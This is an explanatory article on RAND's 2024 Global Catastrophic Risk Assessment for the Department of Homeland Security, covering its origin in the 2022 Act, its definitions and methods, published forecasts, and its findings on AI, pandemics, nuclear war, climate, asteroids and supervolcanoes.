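# Henry H. Willis and RAND's 2024 comparison of AI with pandemics, nuclear war and other global catastrophic risks

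## Why the assessment was made and what it counted as a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is, roughly, a danger that could seriously harm human civilization worldwide. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a team at RAND, a US policy research organization, compared six of these risks for the Department of Homeland Security: nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, and artificial intelligence (AI). The team assessed how bad each could be, how likely it is, how good the evidence is, whether the risk will change over the next decade and what anyone can do about it. They rated the quality of the evidence on AI near the bottom of the six.

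### The 2022 Act and what became of it

Congress asked for the study. In June 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs argued that the government should be better prepared for global catastrophes, even though they are unlikely and hard to foresee. The committee's examples included weapons of mass destruction and asteroids. It also mentioned AI as a potential emerging risk, but only because people might abuse it. In October the Congressional Record (2022) printed a version of the Act as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill, and the Act became law as part of that bill on 23 December 2022.

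The law that passed was more modest than the version the committee had approved in August. The committee's version put the President in charge, supported by a new interagency committee. It also called for a separate report on whether plans for keeping the government running were adequate to the risks, and for a public version of the resulting strategy. None of these provisions is in the U.S. Code. The enacted law instead puts the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge, and requires them to coordinate with officials across the government, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to NASA. It gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate.

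The Secretary had one year to send Congress a detailed assessment, and must send a new one every ten years. Each must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. Congress also wanted estimates for the most worrying individual threats ("where reasonably feasible and credible"), a comprehensive list of threats that includes even very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over ten years. The 30-year total is probably the hardest of these to estimate, and it is not among the six activities that Willis and colleagues list as their share of the work. They agreed to estimate the likelihood of each danger individually, and only where they thought this feasible.

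The deadline was 23 December 2023. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the study on 31 October 2024, ten months later. (The deadline was for a report to Congress, and RAND's study is strictly an input to the government's response, with a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Department's official opinion. So the gap alone does not prove that the Department was late.)

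The assessment was supposed to come first. The Secretary must then add an annex to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which set out how federal agencies work together in a disaster. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe in the United States. Under the U.S. Code, its writers must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure are down, state and local governments are damaged or largely inoperable, and the military is too busy with a conflict, or too damaged, to help much. FEMA has a year after the annex is added to lead a national exercise testing the strategy, and the Secretary has a further year to report to Congress on the results. But the Act sets no date for adding the annex, so the Department can delay it, and every later deadline, indefinitely.

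No public record shows that the annex had been completed or the exercise held by December 2026. In March 2025, FEMA's list of incident annexes covered food and agriculture, power outages, oil and chemical incidents, nuclear and radiological incidents, biological incidents, evacuation and space weather, but not global catastrophe. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), a briefing from Congress's research agency, describes the 2024 national exercise as a hurricane hitting Hawaii. The current one, which began in April 2026 and runs into 2027, simulates the aftermath of cyberattacks on infrastructure. The briefing doesn't link either exercise to the Act.

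This isn't proof, because FEMA keeps some plans containing sensitive information off public systems and the government does not publish the results of national exercises. An annex could therefore exist without public knowledge. Still, a national exercise on the end of civilization would be hard to run unnoticed, so the process most likely stalled after the assessment.

### Willis and the team

Henry Willis led the project with Anu Narayanan. According to RAND's staff page *Henry H. Willis*, he has worked as a water and wastewater engineer and as a program evaluator at the White House budget office, and holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University. He was deputy director of RAND's homeland security division and is now associate director for biosecurity research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology.

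Part of Willis's research is about how to compare dangers that have little in common, which became a practical problem with the 2022 Act. Researchers in this field, called risk ranking, describe every hazard by the same set of attributes, so that people can weigh hazards against one another without reducing each one to a death count. Willis worked on ranking ecological risks, where the attributes include how long the damage lasts, how far people can control it and how well scientists understand it. In 2018 he and other RAND researchers published a method for a national risk characterization, a comparison of the threats facing the Department of Homeland Security. The attributes in that line of work include deaths, economic damage, disruption of government, how predictable an event is and how much uncertainty there is about it.

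The 2024 study grew out of this tradition. Willis and colleagues say their framework reflects the research on how people perceive risks. Baruch Fischhoff, a pioneer of that research, was one of their two peer reviewers.

Nineteen people are credited on the study. Willis and Narayanan worked on the crosscutting themes with Benjamin Boudreaux, Robert Lempert, Chandra Garber, Sunny Bhatt and Emily Lawson. Specialists covered the individual risks, so a finding about AI is best credited first to Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop.

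| Danger | What the team meant by it | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Computer systems that can do tasks such as perception, problem-solving and decisionmaking at or near human level | Nidhi Kalra, Emily Lathrop |
| Asteroid and comet impacts | Collisions of large objects with Earth, causing blast, heat and flying debris | Jan Osburg |
| Nuclear war | Large-scale use in war of weapons powered by fission and fusion | Edward Geist, Alvin Moon |
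| Rapid and severe climate change | Human-induced changes in the climate, largely from greenhouse gases, that do significant harm | Benjamin Lee Preston, Kristin Van Abel |
| Severe pandemics | Disease outbreaks across several countries that affect many people, whether natural, accidental or engineered | Daniel Gerstein, Bianca Espinosa |
| Supervolcanoes | Volcanoes whose explosive eruptions are larger than any that modern humans have experienced | Emmi Yonekura, Tom LaTourrette, Dahlia Anne Goldfeld |

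Five of these come more or less directly from the Act. In place of AI, the U.S. Code has the broader phrase "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". Because it includes accidents, the phrase also goes beyond the committee's concern about abuse. The team narrowed it to AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, and then covered synthetic biology under pandemics. That is a defensible way to make the job manageable, but it leaves other emerging technologies, such as nanotechnology, without a chapter, and their omission is not evidence that they are safe.

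### What counts as a catastrophe

The statute defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Neither definition contains numbers, and Congress left it to others to decide how much harm is significant.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper "Existential Risks" prompted much of the academic work on the subject, used a different threshold. He called a risk existential if it would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction would qualify, but so could a badly programmed superintelligence or a misguided world government that left billions of people alive, if it permanently closed off what humanity might have become. Bostrom gave the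 thinning of the ozone layer as an example of a risk that is not existential, because it affects everyone but people can endure it.

The difference did not change what RAND's team had to study, since the Act covers both kinds of risk. It does affect which outcomes count as existential, especially for AI. If machines permanently ran everything and people survived with no say in it, Bostrom would call that an existential catastrophe. Under the Act it would be only a global catastrophe, because humanity would not be extinct. Readers who know the philosophical literature could easily take the study's statements about existential risk to cover more than they do.

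Even extinction has no agreed definition. The simplest is a population of zero, but Willis and colleagues note that some forecasting research counts humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. People also disagree about who would count as human, for example whether humanity would continue if people uploaded their minds to computers. The team left these questions open and instead looked at more than deaths, sorting harm into four categories: mortality, ecosystem instability, societal instability and reduced human capability.

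A simpler way to define a global catastrophe is to count deaths or damage. A paper submitted to the United Nations' disaster-reduction office sets the threshold at more than 10 million deaths, or more than $10 trillion in damage, on a global scale. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets it, as do several wars and famines. But cancer kills about 10 million people every year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so the threshold, read literally, would make heart disease a global catastrophe every year, which is not what people mean by the term. Willis and colleagues infer that the definition tacitly requires a new event that arrives quickly and from outside the normal run of things. They add that civilization has persisted despite cancer and heart disease.

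Requiring a sudden event solves the cancer problem but would exclude climate change, which does much of its harm gradually. It could also exclude AI. The team describe a path on which people keep building AI into critical infrastructure and the harms accumulate until civilization collapses, with no single event that marks the catastrophe. Counting only deaths and dollars would also miss a collapse of government or a steep fall in survivors' quality of life. The team therefore kept the threshold as one measure among several and explicitly included slow forms of widespread harm.

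What, then, still separates slow harm from AI, which is in, from cancer, which is out? The answer seems to be civilization collapse. The team use the term for a relatively rapid breakdown of social and political order, generally with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of government. Cancer has been killing people for as long as there have been people, and shows no sign of leading there. The other dangers might. (There is some strain in this, since the collapse has to be relatively rapid while the road to it can be long. The two are compatible if a society can weaken for decades and then fail quickly.)

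Collapse also links the Act's two definitions, because it is a catastrophe in itself and could also lead to extinction. Survivors might be unable to deflect an asteroid, or might be left with nuclear materials and pathogens. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have argued that civilization could recover, but how readily it would do so is poorly understood.

The definition was broad partly because people disagree about how much priority very unlikely disasters deserve. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they produce, point to the perhaps 80 trillion people who might yet live and conclude that preventing extinction should come before nearly everything else. Critics answer that this sacrifices living people for hypothetical ones. Some of them also say that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and money away from harms AI is already doing, such as invasions of privacy.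 Willis and colleagues wanted both camps to be able to use the assessment, so they stayed close to the wording of the Act and took no side. This left the category with vague boundaries, so two people can accept every finding in the study and still disagree about whether a given scenario belongs in it.

### What the team read

The team based its assessments on published peer-reviewed, government and private studies, which it found through structured keyword searches of research databases. It used only unclassified, nonsensitive material. That restriction presumably matters most for nuclear war and engineered pathogens, where governments keep some of what they know secret.

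The team ran the searches on 11 September 2023, covering the period since January 2013. The main search, in the academic index Web of Science, returned 251 items on climate change, 178 on asteroids, 114 on nuclear war, 108 on pandemics, 88 on AI and 16 on supervolcanoes. These counts don't measure how much is known about each risk. Geologists can estimate how often supereruptions happen, so the report could give a figure despite the small number of items. The team found 88 items on AI but still called the likelihood of catastrophe deeply uncertain.

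The date of the search matters more than the counts. The search ended more than thirteen months before RAND announced the study. That gap hardly matters for asteroids, but it does for AI, because ChatGPT had been public for less than ten months when the search ended and much of the research it prompted had not yet appeared.

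## How six unlike dangers were put through the same questions

After collecting the literature, Willis and colleagues asked the same set of questions about each danger so that they could describe a volcano and a computer program in the same terms. Their most debatable choice was not to base the comparison on probability.

### Pathways, consequences and timing

Each assessment starts with pathways, the team's word for the different ways a danger might unfold. One pathway for a supervolcano begins when the rock above a magma chamber gives way. The eruption throws sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cools for years. Spelling out the steps also shows what affects the size of the disaster, such as the volcano's latitude and the sulfur content of its gases.

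Each of the team's four categories of harm has its own scale:

| Category | Scale |
|---|---|
| Mortality | Deaths within a few years: millions or fewer, tens of millions, hundreds of millions, billions or more |
| Ecosystem instability | From minor degradation, through significant degradation and a shift to a fundamentally different ecosystem, to destruction |
| Societal instability | Economic losses and failures of government, "of varying degrees" |
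| Reduced human capability | From a minor or significant loss of some capabilities to a complete loss of all of them |

For every category except mortality, they also considered how far the harm would reach, from a single region to the whole globe, and how long it would last, from months to centuries.

The team included the other three categories because they thought a death toll was too narrow a definition of catastrophe. They also thought planners who looked only at deaths might miss ways of preventing a disaster that kills relatively few people but brings social life to a halt.

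Some of the scales are less precise than others, though. The scale for deaths has clear steps, each ten times the last. The scale for societal instability has no real steps, and the team deliberately left human capability loosely defined. They took that idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, and it includes bodily health, ties to other people and control over one's surroundings. The harms most distinctive of AI, such as unstable institutions and people losing the power to make decisions, fall under instability and capability, so the framework is least precise about them.

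The team also said they would focus on direct effects, but their summary of nuclear war includes billions of indirect deaths.

Timing covers how much warning people would get, how fast the harm would arrive and how long it would last. A supervolcano might give weeks or years of warning, devastate its region at once and disturb the climate for years afterwards. The chance of an eruption is unlikely to change in the next decade, but the chance of a catastrophe that people create depends on what they do.

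Some of those dangers come from things people want. The team uses "net risk" to mean the risk that remains after accounting for the benefits of its source and anything people do to reduce it. They apply the term to AI, pandemics and climate change. For instance, biotechnology helps people design pathogens, but people are also more likely to survive disease with better medicine. Asteroids and supervolcanoes bring no benefits, so there is little to subtract from their risk.

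The team did not single out nuclear war here, which is odd, because they note elsewhere that states threaten nuclear attack to prevent one. If deterrence works, it is a benefit of this kind. Net risk also lacks a common unit. There is no agreed rule for weighing better medical care against a chance of human extinction, and the framework does not include one.

### Confidence and uncertainty

The outcome of a global disaster is hard to predict. The team drew a diagram that starts with an event and branches to four possible direct effects: no catastrophe, a catastrophe, the collapse of civilization, or extinction. After each, humanity either recovers or never does. The team then marked how well researchers understand each step.

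Willis and his colleagues had high confidence in only two statements, that people can recover from events short of a catastrophe and that nobody recovers from extinction. Both are fairly obvious, and the second is true by definition. They had medium confidence in their understanding of how people recover from catastrophes, because history offers some examples. They had low confidence about every other step, including whether a catastrophe would bring down civilization and whether the survivors of a collapse would recover.

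In the diagram, "low confidence" beside a path to extinction means that the current understanding of that path could easily change, not that the path has a low probability. If researchers have low confidence in a model in which nuclear war destroys civilization, it doesn't follow that civilization would probably survive.

The team describe the uncertainty about many of these dangers as deep, meaning that any estimate of probability is imprecise at best and nobody fully understands what efforts to reduce the risk would do. Decision researchers, including team member Robert Lempert, usually define deep uncertainty more broadly, as a situation in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. The team use the term "recognized ignorance" for a level beyond deep uncertainty, in which nobody can even identify the possible outcomes.

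Willis and colleagues define aleatory and epistemic uncertainty almost backwards. In standard usage, aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much anyone learns, like the roll of a die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and research can reduce it. The team instead calls uncertainty aleatory when the facts are knowable in principle, and epistemic when they are not.

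The team's example of aleatory uncertainty is the chance of a large object hitting Earth, which astronomers can estimate by tracking orbits. On the standard definition, that uncertainty is mostly epistemic, because better observations will show whether a particular asteroid is on course to hit. The team also write that research can sometimes turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with calling epistemic uncertainty unknowable. This misuse of the terms doesn't damage the comparison, but a reader who knows the standard definitions could think the team expect research to determine the probability of nuclear war, when they mean the opposite.

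### A solar storm as an example

To find points where people could intervene, the team adapted a scheme from M. Granger Morgan, a risk researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. In Morgan's scheme, four processes create a risk: exposure to a danger, the effects of that exposure, how people perceive the effects, and how they value them. The team used the scheme to derive four ways to reduce a risk, which they call mitigation dimensions: making the event less likely, disrupting the mechanism that does the harm, reducing the severity of the effects, and improving response and recovery.

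The RAND report uses a severe solar storm, which can damage electricity grids, only as an illustration. It does not assess space weather, including how likely or how bad such a storm would be.

Giving up electricity would prevent the disaster, but hardly anyone would accept that. Doing without the grid counts as prevention because the team treat the risk as the combination of a storm and a grid. Operators could disrupt the mechanism by burying or shielding equipment, or by installing systems that automatically shut down the grid after a warning. To reduce the severity, they could stockpile high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make, or build small local grids. If the power still failed, food stocks and a well-funded relief operation would support people until engineers restored it.

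A planner can see from this story alone that spare transformers would be useful. But the number worth buying depends on how often such storms occur, which the story doesn't include.

### Why the team did not rely on probabilities

Risk analysts often multiply the probability of an event by its consequences and compare the results. Willis and colleagues estimated likelihoods where they thought the evidence allowed, as for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but they did not base the comparison on these estimates, for two reasons.

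One difficulty was that the evidence is sparse. AI is entirely new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Analysts who lack data sometimes question experts in a structured way and combine their probability estimates. The team thought this would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood dangers, and said they would have low confidence in such estimates from any source "for the foreseeable future".

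The other reason was that the dangers arise in different ways. Supervolcanoes and asteroids are natural and have left a geological record. People have lived with pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons for decades or longer, but these dangers are changing. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Estimates of the probability of a supereruption are therefore based on geological evidence, while estimates for an AI catastrophe are based mostly on opinions about decisions that people have yet to make, a difference that doesn't show when the numbers are listed in a table.

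The team compared what some researchers call storylines, accounts of how each danger could unfold and what would follow. A storyline separates the steps researchers understand from those they don't, and shows where people could stop the sequence. Planners can also test a proposed measure against a storyline, find where the measure fails and revise it.

### What rough numbers add

Governments still have to divide money among these dangers, and even a rough idea of which are bigger would help them. Others have been willing to guess. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, with AI as the largest source of risk.

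In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on the same subject. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with good records on short-range questions. They worked in teams and could earn money for persuasive arguments. Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the institute also rewarded them for predicting other participants' answers. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared many of the results with Ord's estimates. In the table, a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people.

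| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Experts: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | – | 0.8% | – |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | – | 1% | – |
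| Natural causes such as asteroids | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – | 0.05% | – |
| All causes | 16.67% | 1% | 6% | 9.05% | 20% |

(The experts on AI and nuclear war each judged their own field. Ord's column is not strictly comparable, because his definition includes disasters that people survive but never recover from. Hadshar's comparison has no line for climate change.)

RAND's chapter on nuclear war misreports Ord's estimate as 0.01%. The correct figure, which Hadshar gives, is about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. The error understates Ord's estimate by a factor of ten, but correcting it doesn't change the chapter's conclusion that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction.

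The ranking of the dangers depends on whether one asks about catastrophe or extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. This supports the team's view that a single number leaves out too much.

The estimates also differ enormously. Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree on nuclear war, but their estimates differ by a factor of 26 for AI and 330 for engineered pathogens. Bridget Williams, also writing with the institute, reports that biological experts put the chance of extinction from pathogens of either kind at 1.01%, while superforecasters put it at 0.012%. Only seven experts answered that survey, and the institute had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so they may have been unusually worried. Ord asked readers to take his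 figures as showing "the right order of magnitude", according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, but estimates of the risk from pathogens differ by more than one order of magnitude.

Discussion did not help much. In Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organizers report that four months of it moved neither side materially. Even the wording of a question can matter. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. (An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants.)

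There is also no good way yet to tell whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but it reached that standard. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy showed no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. This strongly supports the team's point about sparse evidence.

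Still, AI comes first in all three columns for extinction or existential catastrophe, although the estimates of its size differ. When the institute asked participants how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share. This agreement is some evidence that AI belongs at the top, though weaker evidence than if the sources were independent. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, the movement Ord helped to found, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

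Some economists want to go further and put a monetary value on reducing these risks. In *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), researchers at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan argue that societies spend too little on these dangers partly because nobody can compare reducing them with other uses of money. They modeled the effect of halving all the risks that people wholly or partly create over the next century, and found substantial benefits across a range of plausible risk levels.

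They also explain why rough numbers could be enough. If one danger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction each year and the next largest has a 1 in 10 billion chance, cutting the larger risk by a tenth would do far more good than halving the smaller one, and no plausible error in the estimates would change that. But the real gaps may not be so wide. The superforecasters' estimates for AI and nuclear war differ by a factor of five, which is much less than the difference between their estimate for AI and Ord's.

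The model also has the problems that the team wanted to avoid. Its risk levels draw on expert opinion, and its main version values a year of life in the distant future the same as one today, though Willis and colleagues took no side on that ethical question. Because the model adds the human-made risks together, it can be used to argue for a bigger total budget but not to decide how to divide it.

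Willis and colleagues reply that comparing storylines shows where action would help. They see their study as an early stage in governing these risks, to be followed by judgments about which risks to tolerate and which measures to put first. That is reasonable, but it leaves a government with six lists of useful measures and little help in choosing between the lists. The approach is weakest where nobody can describe the storyline in enough detail. For AI, the team marked response and recovery "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

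The report's chapter on nuclear war includes a table of outside estimates beside the storyline. A similar table for all six dangers, with warnings about how little can be concluded from the numbers, would have been a reasonable compromise and better than leaving Congress to find the estimates elsewhere.

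## What the comparison showed about the other five dangers

Willis and colleagues could estimate the frequency of only two of the six dangers, supervolcanoes and asteroids, with reasonable confidence, and both are very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in any given decade. They expect the dangers that people cause or make worse to grow over the next ten years, but the probabilities of those are much less certain.

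| Danger | Worst consequence | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | Years of cooling and failed harvests, with hundreds of millions to billions of deaths | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about once in 15,000 years | Good on past eruptions, limited on timing and global effects | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | Possible human extinction | About 30 m across: every 100 years. About 300 m: every 100,000 years. About 3,000 m: every 10 million years | Good for asteroids, weaker for comets | Constant or falling |
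| Pandemics | Mass death and severe social disruption | No overall figure | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and damaged ecosystems | Above 2°C this century: over 90%. Above 4°C: less than 1% | Good on temperatures up to 2050, poor on tipping points and knock-on effects | Rising |
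| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and possibly billions of indirect ones | This century: from negligible to over 80% | Good on what the weapons do, weaker on indirect effects | Rising |

### Supervolcanoes and asteroids

A supereruption is at least a hundred times the size of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. Hot gas and rock would kill nearly everyone within about 100 km, but hunger would probably kill far more people. An eruption in the central United States could wipe out perhaps 95% of corn and soybean farming in the country, which grows about a third of the world's corn. The eruption's sulfur could cool the planet for up to three years. Willis and colleagues estimate tens of thousands to tens of millions of deaths in the region, and hundreds of millions to billions from the later loss of food.

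They have low confidence in the larger estimate, because most of the available numbers are speculative. The frequency of supereruptions is better established. Geologists have identified 47, the latest in New Zealand about 26,000 years ago, and they can also look for volcanic sulfur in ice cores. But estimates of the frequency have changed a lot. Older ones put the average gap between supereruptions as high as 714,000 years, while the two most recent put it at 17,000 and 14,300. The estimates fell largely because researchers got better at allowing for eruptions whose traces have eroded or are still buried.

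The team consider warning and evacuation the most promising defense against supervolcanoes. Evacuation saved an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 lives at Pinatubo, but it wouldn't provide food. If hunger would cause most of the deaths, stored food and ways of producing food without much sunlight should matter more, and the team write little about either in the supervolcano chapter.

The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 km across. The team think another asteroid that size would cause human extinction if nobody prepared for it. The long-run averages in the table probably overstate the risk from large asteroids over the next few decades, because astronomers have already found most of those wider than 1 km, and none of them threatens Earth for at least a century. Many smaller ones remain undiscovered. Comets are harder to spot, and astronomers might see one only months before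 impact, but they make up less than 1% of the impact risk.

People can also reduce the risk of an asteroid impact. In 2022, NASA tested one method of deflection by crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid. A real mission would need years of warning, so better telescopes help by finding asteroids earlier.

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, argues that natural dangers like these are greater than analysts estimate because modern civilization is fragile. Humans survived the Toba supereruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, but they did not depend on global trade, electricity or a few major grain-growing regions. Their survival is good evidence that a supereruption need not cause extinction, but much weaker evidence that a civilization like ours would survive one.

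Baum's argument is about how much harm an eruption would do, so it doesn't change the 15,000-year figure, but it suggests paying more attention to smaller eruptions. In 2010 a fairly minor one in Iceland stopped air traffic over Europe for days. Eruptions one step below a supereruption, about a tenth of the size, happen once or twice every thousand years, or a 3–6% chance in the next 30 years. The team expect one of these to cause at least regional disruption, and if Baum is right, the harm could be considerably worse.

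### Pandemics

People are moving into wild habitats, farming more animals and traveling more, which gives diseases more chances to jump from animals to humans and spread. Willis and colleagues estimate that natural pandemics could become two to four times as frequent through 2100, with one on the scale of COVID-19 every 25 to 50 years instead of every 100.

The strong evidence on pandemics is about how often they will happen, not how bad they will be. COVID-19 had killed about 7 million people by September 2023, according to official counts, which is below the 10 million deaths that some researchers use as the threshold for a global catastrophe (although estimates that include unrecorded deaths are higher). The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 million to 100 million. The team also considered a hypothetical disease that infected a quarter of humanity and killed a tenth of those infected.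 About 200 million people would die, which would be a catastrophe but nowhere near extinction.

There is very little evidence on the risk from laboratory accidents. The team cite an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that accidents worldwide in one kind of high-risk research have a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Over 30 years, the chance is about 0.5% to 21%. A government could reasonably treat the low end as a minor problem and the high end as an emergency.

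Engineered pathogens are even harder to assess, because the risk depends on people's intentions. The team distinguish between making people ill near where an attacker releases a pathogen, which they think is increasingly feasible, and starting a pandemic, which requires a pathogen that keeps spreading from person to person. In one experiment, researchers altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, but the altered virus no longer killed them. This is some evidence that a virus that is both deadly and contagious is difficult to make, but a single experiment doesn't show that the two properties always trade off.

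The team conclude that a deliberate pandemic is unlikely to become a bigger risk than a natural one within ten years, but they expect people to overcome many, if not most, of the technical obstacles within about 30 years.

### Climate change

The world will probably warm by more than 2°C this century under current policies and commitments. Willis and colleagues regard that much warming as catastrophic for some regions but not for the world as a whole. They are more worried about warming above 4°C, which they consider potentially catastrophic but give a probability of less than 1%. The United Nations figures they use also imply about a one in five chance of passing 3°C, but the summary table doesn't include this estimate.

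The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, praised the study and stressed that it did not class climate change as an existential risk. He's right, because the team found no good evidence that climate change would cause human extinction. He also pointed to their discussion of deaths. Some researchers count an event as a catastrophe only if it kills a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people, and the team found no published study suggesting that climate change could kill that many in a single event. They add that even the cumulative deaths over a century would fall short.

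But Pielke also describes the risks as local and regional, not global, which goes further than the team did. In the passage he quotes, they write that any *one* effect of climate change might not be a global catastrophe, but they add just afterwards that many climate disasters together could be. The threshold of 2 billion deaths, which they call a very high bar, also applies to only one of their four kinds of harm.

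Their own warning about extreme warming is fairly serious. At 4°C, large regions could become too hot to live in unless people adapted. Droughts, floods and failed harvests could also cause migration and conflict, though nobody can say with much confidence how much. Estimates for tipping points, where part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, are almost too wide to be useful. Experts put the chance that the Amazon rainforest will collapse by 2100 at anywhere from 5% to 95%, even with moderate warming.

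A probability just under 1% doesn't justify ignoring the possibility of 4°C of warming. The chance of a supereruption over a hundred years is about 0.7%, and nobody suggests taking supervolcanoes off the list. The comparison is imperfect, because a supereruption is more certain to be catastrophic than that much warming. Pielke's conclusion that climate change is not existential is compatible with the team's conclusion that it could be catastrophic.

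### Nuclear war

The study is inconsistent about whether nuclear war could end humanity. In the summary table, the team writes that "severe ecological damage could result in human extinction." In the chapter on nuclear war, they think extinction is possible if somebody designs and uses the weapons for that purpose, but otherwise unlikely with any arsenal that has existed or that they expect to exist.

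They considered two ways it might happen, the first being radioactive fallout. In 1976 the physicist Bernard Feld estimated that a bomb with one megaton of fission yield, exploding at ground level, would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometers. Covering all the land on Earth would take roughly 60,000 of these bombs. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, but most were far smaller than a megaton.

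The other is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet. The team calculate that, on the most pessimistic assumptions, dropping fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs on each city of at least 10 million people would send up to 165 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs put up 750 million to 2,500 million tonnes. In a footnote they concede that the soot could reach extinction levels if bombs hit every city of more than a million people and all of them burned in the worst possible way, but they consider this implausible.

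The chapter's version is better to rely on because it includes the reasoning. However, it mainly concerns extinction from the war's physical effects, rather than the poorly understood possibility that a collapse of civilization could lead to extinction.

Extinction aside, nuclear war has the worst plausible outcome of the three dangers that the team expect to grow. They estimate that, besides the deaths, it could destroy hundreds of trillions of dollars of economic value. They think a war will probably become more likely and potentially more destructive over the decade. China is enlarging its arsenal, Russia may rely more on nuclear weapons after its invasion of Ukraine, and North Korea is building more advanced missiles.

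The team also warned that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, might expire in February 2026 without a replacement. It did, which removed the last legally binding limits on the world's two largest arsenals. This fits the trend the team described and leaves both countries freer to build more weapons, but it doesn't show that war has become likelier by any particular amount. Russia had already weakened the treaty by suspending its participation in 2023.

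### Converting the figures to 30 years

Congress asked about the next 30 years, but many of the figures are annual rates or average gaps between events. Converting them is simple if the risk stays the same every year. If *p* is the chance of an event in one year, the chance of avoiding one is 1 − *p* for a single year and (1 − *p*)³⁰ for 30 years. The chance of at least one event in 30 years is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰.

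| Event | Chance per year | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Impact by an object about 3,000 m across | 0.00001% | about 0.0003% |
| Supereruption | 0.0067% | about 0.2% |
| Impact by an object about 30 m across | 1% | about 26% |
| Large-scale nuclear war, on Martin Hellman's estimate | 1% | about 26% |

Hellman is a mathematician who has applied probabilistic risk assessment to nuclear war. Engineers use this technique to estimate the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the steps leading up to it. He puts the annual risk of nuclear war at around 1%, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. Over 30 years, that range implies a risk of 9% to 60%.

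The table gives a small asteroid impact and a nuclear war the same probability, 26%, but the evidence for the two figures is very different. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate how often one should hit. (The chance of losing a city to an impact is lower than 26%, because most of the planet is ocean or thinly populated.) There have been no nuclear wars between nuclear powers to count, and a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which Willis and colleagues cite, found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of one.

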